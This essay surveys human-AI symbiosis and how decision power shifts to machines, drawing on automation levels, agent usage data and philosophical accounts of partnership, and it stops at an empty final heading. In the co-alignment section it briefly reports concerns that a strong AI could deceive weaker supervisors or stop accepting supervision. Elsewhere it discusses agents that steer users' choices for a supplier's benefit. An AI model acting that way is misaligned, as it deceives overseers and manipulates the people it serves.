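# Human-AI symbiosis and the shift of decision-making power from people to machines

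## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Human-AI symbiosis means a close and lasting relationship between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and those who use the term usually expect the relationship to benefit people. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote of "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, when few people had used a computer. Today the relationship consists mostly of people handing small decisions to machines. For example, a phone picks the route to work, and a bank's software sorts loan applicants before anyone at the bank reviews them. Since 2025, ordinary customers have also had AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal they are given.

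Delegation means letting a machine carry out all or part of a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. It doesn't always shift decision-making power, which is the ability to set the goal, determine the options, choose among them or overturn the choice. Someone who uses a calculator to work out a monthly mortgage payment delegates the arithmetic but keeps all of that power. They give up some of it if they ask a chatbot which lender to approach and then phone the one it names, even though they still contact the lender themselves.

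### The four stages of a decision

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided decision work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper gives a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. A rule that a human must approve every decision therefore sets the level of automation for choosing an action, but not for gathering or analysing the information behind it.

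Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. Software gathers her record of past loans and credit cards. It does not collect rent payments, so the record omits her ten years of paying rent on time. From this record, a statistical model estimates a 16% chance that she will default. The bank earns $1,000 on a loan of this size if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on average if she does not, so it breaks even at a default risk of about 14%. At 16% the bank expects to lose $120 on her, and the software recommends a refusal. A loan officer looks at the screen and agrees, and the software sends the letter.

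The officer could make the final decision. But if the record had included rent and the estimate had fallen to 12%, the same rule would have given an expected profit of $160 and a recommendation to lend. The outcome depended on the gathering stage, before the officer saw anything. To use his authority, he would have to know that rent was missing, have time to ask for it, and expect no trouble from his manager for overruling the model. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes him even less likely to use that authority.

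People kept some of the power in this example. A manager chose the 14% line, and whoever built the model chose what to leave out of the record. "The computer decided" is often shorthand for a decision that people made earlier about applicants in general.

A purchase by an AI agent runs through the same stages in a few minutes. A man asks an agent to find him a washing machine for under $700. The agent opens some shops and not others, for reasons that may have nothing to do with him. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, records that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, did not identify itself as an agent. The agent then summarizes several hundred reviews in a few lines, which determines how much a low price counts against a long guarantee. It shows him three machines, he picks one, and the agent pays.

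He made the choice, but only among the three machines that the agent had opened. Controlling which options a decider sees is a form of power over the decision, called agenda control. Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, expected this to be the most common arrangement by 2035. In an essay for Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, he described people who have full control over which option they take from a list that a system has already shortened. The list leaves out options that look obviously wrong, that are hard to translate into code, or that the system never gathered information about. Cascio thought the loss could be minor as long as people can choose something outside the list and know that they can.

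That condition matters more than the narrowing itself. A good shop assistant also narrows the options, and a buyer may well choose better from three washing machines than from four hundred.

Products differ in when they ask for permission. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has approval steps for sensitive operations, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, while Comet carries on by itself once the user has started it. People seem to want to be asked. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents that would represent people's household energy preferences, every participant at first preferred an agent that advised and acted only with explicit permission, though some would allow it more independence as it earned their trust. Participants also worried about who would supply the agent, such as an energy company. This concern seems to address the greater risk, because users give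 permission only at the last stage, and a self-interested supplier can do most of its steering before then.

### The biological vocabulary

Who holds power over a decision is a separate question from who gains from the arrangement. To describe the gains, writers on AI have borrowed words from biology, sometimes loosely. In biology, symbiosis is a close and lasting association between different organisms, such as the fungus and alga that grow as a single body in a lichen. Symbiosis need not benefit both sides. A tapeworm in a human gut also lives in symbiosis with its host, but that relationship is parasitism, in which one party gains at the other's expense.

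Writers who recommend human-AI symbiosis nearly always mean mutualism, a relationship that leaves both parties better off than they would be apart. For example, fungi on a tree's roots supply it with phosphorus from the soil and receive sugar in return. Another form of symbiosis is commensalism, in which one party gains and the other is hardly affected, as with barnacles that ride on a whale.

Mutualism depends on conditions. In soil already rich in phosphorus, a tree may keep feeding a fungus that supplies little it needs, and the partnership becomes closer to parasitism. The definition's comparison, "better off than without each other", is also hard to apply to AI. Whether a scoring model benefits the loan applicant depends on whether she would otherwise face a careful human officer or a prejudiced one. It is unclear what would make the model itself better off. In practice, the other party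 is often the company that runs the software.

Domestication comes closest to describing power. People breed a species over many generations for their own purposes, until it depends on them. Maize holds its kernels so firmly on the cob that it cannot spread its seed without farmers, yet it covers far more land than its wild ancestor. A species can therefore benefit by growing in number while another species controls its reproduction. Russ White, who also contributed to the Pew Research Center essays, predicted that people could lose the ability to make decisions and end up "domesticated". He expected their masters to be a much smaller group of humans, who would use the machines to hold that power.

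### How far delegation has gone

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public records of what people hand to agents. It draws on hundreds of millions of queries made by users of Perplexity's Comet browser between July 9 and October 22, 2025. Five of its six authors work for Perplexity. The researchers counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email, so a plain web search did not qualify. They then sorted the agentic queries of 100,000 randomly sampled agent users by topic and by the tasks in each. Productivity work made up 36% of these queries, learning and research 21%, and shopping 10%.

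The task counts roughly match the stages of a decision. The table shows the share of agentic queries on each subject that included each task. One query can include several tasks, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

| Subject of the query | Search | Summarise or analyse | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 71.9% | 57.9% | 19.8% filled a cart; under 5% bought |
| Services | 54.5% | 45.1% | 20.2% bought |
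| Flights and transport | 93.4% | 63.1% | 9.5% booked |
| Lodging | 92.9% | 67.5% | 5.5% booked |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | 54.2% | 25.0% booked |
| Investments and banking | 28.8% (stocks) | 75.0% (investments) | 7.8% bought or sold stocks |
| Job applications | 57.1% | 26.3% | 65.7% completed applications |

For purchases, most users let the agent search and summarise but made the payment themselves. This may be because users were cautious or because the agent was bad at checkouts, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Job applications are an exception, perhaps because a bad application does the sender so little harm. The low purchase figures are less reassuring than they look, because an agent can rule out a product, such as a washing machine, while searching and summarising.

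The sample consists of early adopters, because Comet was new, and excludes corporate accounts. An automatic classifier labeled the tasks, and its labels matched a reference set of 1,000 queries 81% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how often people are replaced rather than assisted, since a user may break a job into pieces and delegate only some of them.

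Perplexity's later agent, Computer, works for much longer on its own. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests on Computer and on the company's search product. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that the time to complete a matched task fell from 269 minutes to 36. Follow-up requests shifted towards checking and extending the result, so people did more of their part after the work than during it. This is again largely a company's account of its own product.

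Figures on businesses are broader and vaguer. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. A table of the same survey in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in the two weeks ending November 16, 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending October 4, 2026.

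The newest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0%, but it comes from a differently worded question. Because of an executive order, the Bureau had replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share of firms answering "do not know" jumped from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the jump.

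Large firms are more likely to use AI than very small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison averaged six successive surveys, the last for October 4, and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. A count of firms therefore understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

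Other measures are far higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Differences in who answers and what counts as use probably explain much of the spread.

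A firm can also use AI without delegating decisions to it. It counts as a user if one employee asks a chatbot to polish an email. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reported on a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had graduated from the bank's training programme. In 2026, 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had agentic AI. These graduates are hardly typical owners, but even in a group so quick to adopt AI, most users did not have agents.

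### What experts expected in 2022

Cascio and White wrote their essays for a canvass that Pew and Elon University ran in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that the canvass asked whether, by 2035, the designers of AI-powered systems would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of the 540 technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists who responded, 56% expected that they would not and 44% that they would. The organisers called the canvass nonscientific, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. The answers also mix predictions with hopes, since the organisers described the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that control will be easy.

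The pessimists argued that the companies and governments behind the dominant tools have little incentive to give up control, and that people will trade control for convenience, as they already do. Many optimists trusted the market, reasoning that firms will have to leave customers in charge to keep them. Others counted on regulation and better design. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, thought delegation would depend on the stakes. He could imagine people delegating simple investments but could not see an AI system ever deciding which house someone should buy. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real question would be which humans are in control and whether they understand the systems they operate, a view the loan example seems to support.

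Writers on human-AI symbiosis take four broad positions. Advocates of partnership argue that people and machines have different strengths and can make better decisions together than either could alone. Some of them would add nature as a third partner, arguing that organisms, ecosystems and evolution also solve problems and that any lasting arrangement has to respect how they do it. Opponents of the symbiosis metaphor think machines should remain tools, with people setting the goals and answering for the results. The most pessimistic writers think a partnership may serve people well for a time but will stop doing so once machines, or their owners, no longer need people's cooperation.

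## The case for a partnership of people and machines

The simplest argument for partnership is that people and machines can divide work between them. Some advocates go further and argue that a machine someone relies on every day becomes part of that person's mind, or that people and advanced machines will have to adapt to each other's values.

### A division of labour

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, modeled the partnership on the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larva feeds inside the fig. He contrasted this with two existing arrangements. With older machinery, a human operator supplied all the direction and the machine only extended the operator's arm or eye. In newer automated control systems, the remaining operators mostly did what engineers had failed to automate, so they were there "more to help than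 to be helped". He counted neither as symbiosis and thought that no true symbiosis between people and computers existed yet.

Licklider wanted such a partnership partly because of what he found when he recorded his own working hours. In 1957 he looked for a study of how people in technical jobs spend their thinking time, found none, and tracked his own. About 85% of the time he called thinking went into getting ready to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. Each experimenter had defined the ratio of speech to noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

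This was one man observing himself, and he said he hoped he was untypical. But the record shows why he wanted a computer to take over the preparation. A person would then have more time for judgment and could attempt questions that had previously involved too much drudgery.

In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, plot graphs and, where statistics sufficed, make a first evaluation of possible courses of action. All this had to happen quickly. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle is over, receives 20 feet of printed numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

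Of the four stages of a decision, this plan gives the machine much of the gathering and analysis and leaves the choice to the person. As the loan example showed, much can go wrong before the choice. Licklider partly allowed for this, since the operator would approve the data the computer found and could ask for a graph drawn in several ways. But converting the six speech experiments involved more than clerical work, because somebody had to decide which definition of the ratio to use. A machine that chose the definition without asking would have taken over a small part of the decision.

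Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in human history, but he gave no reason why machines would still need people afterwards.

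### The machine as an extension of the person

Two years later, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, published *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). Licklider had described two organisms, but Engelbart described a single system made up of a person and the language, tools and methods that person had trained in. On this view, anyone who can write a memo with pencil and paper is already "augmented", and a computer adds another tool.

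To show how much a tool affects thought, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to make the letters larger if they hurried. He asked what would have become of commerce, government and careful argument if people had never had a better writing tool. He then imagined an improvement, a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. Easier copying would change how writers planned and thought, because they could write down ideas in any order, rearrange them later, and so follow a more complicated line of reasoning.

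Engelbart credited the added intelligence to the whole system, but the goals belonged to the human. He assumed that the key decision in solving a hard problem would come from the person's own understanding, and that everything the system did beforehand was meant to build it. A chatbot that gives a correct answer its user cannot follow would therefore achieve only half of what he wanted.

Licklider and Engelbart both left the goals and the main decisions with people, at least at first, so the difference between them is easy to exaggerate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the modern dispute over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool back to the two men, and describes Licklider's computer as a "co-equal partner". Licklider did compare it to a colleague, but he gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in judging what was relevant. The two men differed more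 about the long run, because Licklider thought the computer might eventually carry on alone, while the machine in Engelbart's system has no goals to pursue once the human leaves.

### The extended mind

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) later gave Engelbart's picture a stronger form in *The extended mind*, arguing that some of a person's thinking literally takes place outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to turn it on the screen, including the time to select the button. They use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. If an implant in the brain did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to call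 it something else just because it happens on a screen.

They then extended the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because its entries guide what he does just as her memories guide her.

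A critic might object that someone could take the notebook away. They replied that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, or she could have too much to drink, and nobody would deny her the belief because of that possibility. What counts is whether the information is there when the person needs it. They named four features that make Otto's case clear:

- He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
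- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary. They thought the internet, as people used it in 1998, would usually fail several of these conditions.

An AI assistant can pass the extended mind argument's tests for some purposes. Suppose a woman tells an assistant which medicines she is allergic to and later asks it for the list. She supplied the information and accepted it then, so the assistant is serving as her notebook. If she asks whether to refinance her mortgage, the answer is new to her and she has never checked it, so accepting it automatically would be automation bias. The argument therefore supports treating an assistant's record of what someone has told it as part of that person, but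 it gives much less support to treating the assistant's judgments that way.

Without the fourth condition, the judgments would count as the user's beliefs, but then anyone who could alter the machine could plant beliefs in its user. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook, but left the question open. They did conclude that if the notebook is part of Otto, interfering with it may be as morally serious as interfering with him. By the same reasoning, a company that changes or shuts down an AI assistant its customers depend on might owe them more than the maker of an ordinary product does.

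Clark's later work applies the idea to chatbots. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that it is basic to human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources, and that remembering this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Clark expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. Such extensions need not copy what brains do. Clark and the philosopher Robert Wilson, cited on this point in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, stressed that the inner and outer parts usually contribute very different things.

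Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that most safety research misses much of the influence AI already has, because it treats an AI system as an outside agent that people must constrain. In their view, software often selects what people see before they begin to deliberate, as when a music service learns a listener's taste and then chooses the next song. They borrow the name "System 0" for this early filtering, by analogy with psychologists' fast "System 1" and slow "System 2" thinking. Oversight that begins with the person's conscious choice comes too late to catch this filtering. This is the same problem as agenda control in the washing machine example.

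The proposed remedy is "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI system limit each other. People remain responsible for goals, moral judgment and interpreting context, while AI finds patterns and estimates probabilities. Designers would build systems that show their sources and uncertainty, make sources easy to compare, and prompt users to check an answer when the stakes are high.

Gutoreva and colleagues argue that the existing theory of levels of automation, which engineers might think already covers all this, assumes a supervisor whose judgment stays intact. An agent that works through a long task can change the habits of thought that its user would need to supervise it. That is a good reason to look beyond the user's final approval. But a designer who thinks of AI purely as a tool could adopt all their measures, so the case for the measures doesn't depend on AI being part of the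 self. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its claims, which draw mainly on chatbots, may not hold for agents. They also consider the objection that a machine cannot be a partner because it cannot share intentions, which defenders of the tool view press much harder. They answer that what matters is how the interaction changes people's thinking and behaviour.

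### Adapting to each other's values

An AI system is aligned to the degree that its goals give weight to what is good for people. Researchers usually try to align AI in one direction, by fitting the machine to human values. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this one-way approach will fail with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

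Supervision is part of the problem, because developers train today's models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people cannot rate work they cannot follow. Some researchers have tried using a weaker AI system to supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised the far more capable GPT-4, and GPT-4 still showed much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this result will hold for more advanced systems, since a stronger model might deceive its weaker supervisor, and a superintelligence might see no reason to keep accepting supervision. They also think that a system that obeys rules without understanding why people made them will fail in situations the rules do not cover. Human values also vary between cultures and change over time, so any fixed set of them goes out of date.

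Their alternative combines outside control with something like a conscience. People would make the final decisions, helped by automated tools that look for differences between an AI system's values and human ones. Developers would also build self-awareness, empathy and an understanding of other minds into AI early, while people can still control it. Zeng and colleagues compare this to teaching a child. They recognise that a machine that understands other minds well is also better able to deceive them, so they do not rely on the conscience alone. As evidence that such a conscience is possible, they cite early experiments in which software agents put another's interests before their own.

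Zeng and colleagues think people would have to change too. They expect very advanced AI to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they think humans should adapt their laws and respect its privacy. In return, AI would have to act altruistically towards people and keep them safe. Both would commit to trusting each other and respecting different kinds of intelligence. The way people treat nature also matters, because AI would learn from it how to treat people. The arrangement applies only to systems that match or surpass human intelligence, because less intelligent ones could not help design it.

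The best argument for letting values change is historical. An AI system that had permanently adopted the values of most European governments in 1750 would have defended slavery. This shows that machines should keep up with changes in human values, but not that they should help bring those changes about. For that stronger claim, Zeng and colleagues mainly argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep conventional human values, so people who want to live alongside it need values compatible with its own. This is closer to a practical reason for adapting to a powerful AI than to an argument that the new values would be better.

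It also weakens the promise that people will make the final decisions. The man who bought a washing machine might tell his agent that he wants the cheapest one, then, after a year of its reports on repairs, prefer to pay more for a machine that lasts. He may have learned something about repairs, or the agent may have steered him because its supplier earns a higher commission on expensive machines. He makes the final choice either way, but if the agent steered him, he is applying a standard that it gave him. Zeng and colleagues offer no test for distinguishing these cases, and their oversight tools would themselves correct human biases. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" of harmony and that a failure by either side would ruin the arrangement.

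### When a pair beats the machine

Most of these proposals rest on complementarity, the claim that two judges with different weaknesses can do better together than either could alone. Whether they do depends partly on arithmetic.

Suppose a person and a machine each judge whether 100 loan applicants will repay. The person is right in 80 cases and the machine in 85. Both are wrong in 5. It follows that both are right in 70 cases, only the machine is right in 15, and only the person is right in 10.

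| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 |

Because each answer is yes or no, the two disagree only when exactly one is right, which happens in 25 cases. Someone who always picked the right answer in those cases would get 70 + 25 = 95 right. Advocates of partnership hope for this gain of ten over the machine alone.

The hard part is picking the right answer when the person and the machine disagree. If *p* is the share of disagreements in which the person picks correctly, the pair's score is 70 + 25*p*. Always accepting the machine's answer gives 85, while tossing a coin gives 82.5. The machine is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, or 60%, so the pair beats the machine only if the person picks correctly in more than 60% of them.

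Deferring to the machine the right number of times doesn't help much unless the person also picks the right cases. Suppose the person knows that the machine is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements and so defers in 15 of them, chosen at random. On average, the person will then be correct in 9 of those 15 and in 4 of the 10 where they overrule the machine, which brings the overall total to 83. Gutoreva and colleagues draw on a distinction between errors in how often people rely on AI and errors in telling which cases it will get right. Here the person relies on the machine as often as they should but can't tell which cases it will get right, and so does worse than the machine would alone.

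Knowing what information the machine lacks does help. The loan officer in the earlier example might learn that the software has no data on rent payments. Suppose that 10 of the 25 disagreements concern applicants with long records of paying rent, and that he is right about 8 of those. Of the other 15 disagreements, the machine is right about 13. If he overrules it only for the applicants with long rent records, the pair gets 8 + 13 = 21 disagreements right and scores 91. He can improve the result without being a better judge than the machine in general, as long as he has one reliable fact about its mistakes and the authority to act on it.

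Kapusta (2025), in *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology*, proposes setting in advance how much authority people have over each kind of decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. His examples are 0.9 for ethical questions, 0.6 for medical diagnosis and 0.3 for financial analysis, though he says he chose the numbers arbitrarily. Such a rule would work if a machine's errors depended only on the subject, but in the loan case they fall among applicants who rent. A low setting for all of finance would discourage the loan officer from stepping in on those applications, where he is most useful.

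The gain also depends on the two judges making different mistakes. If all 15 of the machine's errors were among the person's 20, they would disagree in only 5 cases, the machine would be right in all 5, and no method of choosing between their answers could raise the score above 85. This is a problem for proposals that people and AI should adapt to each other. A loan officer who learns the job from the software may start to make the same mistakes it does, and the pair will then agree more often without becoming more accurate.

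As machines get better, people have even less room to improve the result. Suppose the machine is now right in 95 cases, the person stays at 80, and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in 19 cases, and the machine is right in 17 of them. The person would have to pick correctly in more than 89% of disagreements to improve on the machine alone, and even perfect picking would raise the score only from 95 to 97. This is one way Licklider's interim could end without anyone deciding to end it. According to Tong's review, pairs in experiments so far have tended to do worse than AI alone on decisions but to gain from working together when creating content.

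### What a good partnership requires

The argument for partnership holds only if the person and the machine decide better together than either would alone, the partnership preserves the person's values, and the person can withdraw from it.

A partnership can be better without being more accurate. Licklider mostly wanted to save time, so a pair that matched the machine's accuracy and spared a scientist hours of converting data would satisfy him. But then the person has to contribute something else, such as choosing the question. That contribution doesn't appear in the 100 cases, because somebody had already decided to predict repayment.

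Whether values survive is harder to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest tracking how far people's conclusions diverge from an AI system's suggestions under matched conditions. If they never diverge, that is a warning sign, though it could also mean the suggestions are good. A more direct test would be to ask whether people still endorse a change in their priorities after learning how it came about and who profited.

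The biological model is a poor guide to withdrawal, because neither the fig nor the wasp can leave. Clark and Chalmers describe a similar dependence in people, since removing the external part of an extended mind lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. The better an assistant fits into someone's thinking, the harder it is to give up. New Scientist reports that Clark worries about how vulnerable people become if power cuts or other failures take away the online services they think with. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people who stop practising independent judgment may eventually find that recovering it takes too much effort.

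As advocates can point out, people already depend on writing and electricity and are better off for it. A person who depends on a tool can often change suppliers, though. Otto could copy his notebook into another one in an afternoon. But someone whose assistant has learned their preferences over several years may be unable to take that knowledge to a competitor, and the company that holds it can then raise the price or change the assistant's behaviour with less risk of losing them.

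## The case for adding nature as a third partner

Some advocates of human-AI partnership want to add a third partner, natural intelligence, by which they mean the capacity of organisms, ecosystems and evolution to solve problems and adapt. Critics doubt that this capacity should be called intelligence.

Noubar Afeyan runs Flagship Pioneering, a firm that founds biotechnology companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna. In his *2025 Annual Letter*, Afeyan (2025) expects human, machine and natural intelligence to combine into what he calls "polyintelligence". People would contribute imagination, machines would add speed and scale, and nature would supply solutions that have evolved over billions of years.

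### What counts as intelligence

Afeyan defines intelligence as the capacity to learn and to encode that learning in models of the world that lead to effective action. These models must change in response to feedback. They can consist of computer code, genes, or connections between nerve cells, and whatever has them need not be conscious or intend anything.

A flu virus, for example, makes small errors when it copies itself. Copies that people's immune systems recognise from earlier winters mostly fail to spread, while copies with a changed surface spread more easily. After a few years, the virus's genes carry a record of which surfaces get past human immunity. In Afeyan's terms, the genes are the model and survival is the feedback. No single virus particle learns anything, so the intelligence, if that is the right word, belongs to the whole population over many generations.

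He also includes plants and markets. Winter wheat flowers only after weeks of cold, because its cells keep a chemical record of the winter. When frost ruins part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises and people in Norway buy less coffee, even if they never heard about the frost.

Afeyan's definition covers the flu virus. It excludes a thermostat, which reacts to temperature but never revises its rule. It probably also excludes a river, apart from the life in it, because a river carves a channel but has no model to correct when things go badly.

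Some critics reject the wide definition. Briggs, in *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, argues that finding its way through a maze doesn't make slime mould intelligent, because the mould only follows an algorithm. But that reasoning would also rule out every computer, so people who call software intelligent can't easily use it against mould.

### Whale codas and new proteins

One of Afeyan's examples is the sperm whale, which communicates in codas, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. He writes that machine learning revealed an "alphabet" in them. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) analysed 8,719 codas recorded off Dominica between 2005 and 2018, from at least 60 whales of one clan.

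Earlier researchers had sorted this clan's codas into 21 fixed types. Sharma and colleagues showed that a few features combine to produce them. Rhythm, the relative spacing of the clicks, came in 18 patterns, and tempo, the overall length, came in five. A whale can also gradually lengthen or shorten its codas over a series, which the researchers called rubato, after the musical term. About 4% of codas have an extra click at the end, called an "ornament".

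Other whales seem to notice these changes. When two whales clicked at the same time, their codas differed in length by 0.099 seconds on average. If they had matched only the type of coda, the expected difference would have been 0.129 seconds. After an ornament, the second whale was more likely to join in, pause or stop.

Identifying one of 21 coda types takes at most five yes-or-no questions. Combining 18 rhythms, 5 tempos, an optional ornament and three kinds of rubato (longer, shorter or steady) gives 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 possible codas, and identifying one of those takes up to ten questions. A coda could therefore carry up to twice as much information as people had thought. The whales don't use every combination, but at least 143 occur frequently.

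Nobody knows what the codas mean. Sharma and colleagues studied only their structure. To test meaning, researchers would have to play codas to wild whales and watch the response, and the team warned that this could have lasting effects on a very vulnerable population.

Machines also did less in this study than Afeyan suggests. People marked the clicks by hand, with the help of software, though he writes that there were too many for people ever to sort that way. The 18 rhythms came from earlier research, and the researchers found the new features by plotting exchanges between whales in a new way and then running statistical tests. Later work relies more on machine learning. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) reports vowel-like patterns in the sound of the clicks, and *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*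 (2026) proposes a neural network that processes rhythm and sound separately. In the 2026 paper, working out what codas encode is still a goal.

The machine does more in Afeyan's protein example. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of them. Generate Biomedicines, which Flagship founded, analysed millions of proteins to learn how their structure relates to their function. Its model, Chroma, generates proteins that don't exist in nature and might work as medicines. This is Afeyan's account of his own firm's product, and he gives no test results.

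The protein example fits Afeyan's definition well, since DNA preserves what worked in evolution and the model learns from that record. The word "partner" fits less well, because the company still picks the disease and decides which proteins to make. Nature influences the options only as a source of information, through the natural proteins the model learned from. Afeyan himself writes of "innovating beyond its current capabilities", an aim that fits poorly with calling nature a partner.

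### Other routes to the idea

The artist James Bridle starts from relationships. In passages quoted in Popova's *Ways of Being*, Bridle's book of the same name describes intelligence as something a creature does with its body and with others. An octopus, for example, does it with its whole body. People should therefore look for intelligence in other species on those species' terms, instead of testing for it in a laboratory. Bridle hopes that AI, as a mind unlike ours, will get people used to the idea that there are many kinds of mind, and concludes that everything is intelligent and, partly for that reason, deserves care.

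In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues start from the duties relatives have to each other. They were responding to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito that, in their view, still put human flourishing first. Three of them draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and none claims to speak for a whole people.

Noelani Arista retells the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body grew into the first taro plant. His younger brother tended the plant, and it fed every later generation. Arista suggests treating AI with the same give and take, and she warns that treating it as a slave that enriches its developers would also damage relations among people.

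Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner party with mostly Native friends. Most opposed it, some vehemently, and one guest later wrote that companies had already developed AI as an exploitative technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of the Cree language, said he would accept an AI as a relative but would treat it differently from a human one, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. Pechawis is less afraid of rogue machines than of obedient ones that serve governments and corporations that hold the values that led to genocide against Indigenous people.

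Suzanne Kite writes from Lakota thought, in which stones are ancestors that know things and want to help. AI runs on hardware made of minerals, so for her a relationship with AI includes a relationship with the mines they come from. She declines to argue about which beings are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship, so her case doesn't depend on a definition like Afeyan's.

A third route comes from astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) ask whether a whole planet could be intelligent, given that groups such as insect colonies make decisions collectively. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, describes the paper as a "thought experiment" about cognitive activity on a planetary scale. The response to ozone depletion suggests what this might look like. Scientists found that certain chemicals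 were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer has begun to recover. On this view, people and their machines would be parts of the planet's intelligence, so it makes little sense to count nature as a separate third member.

### From intelligence to a say in decisions

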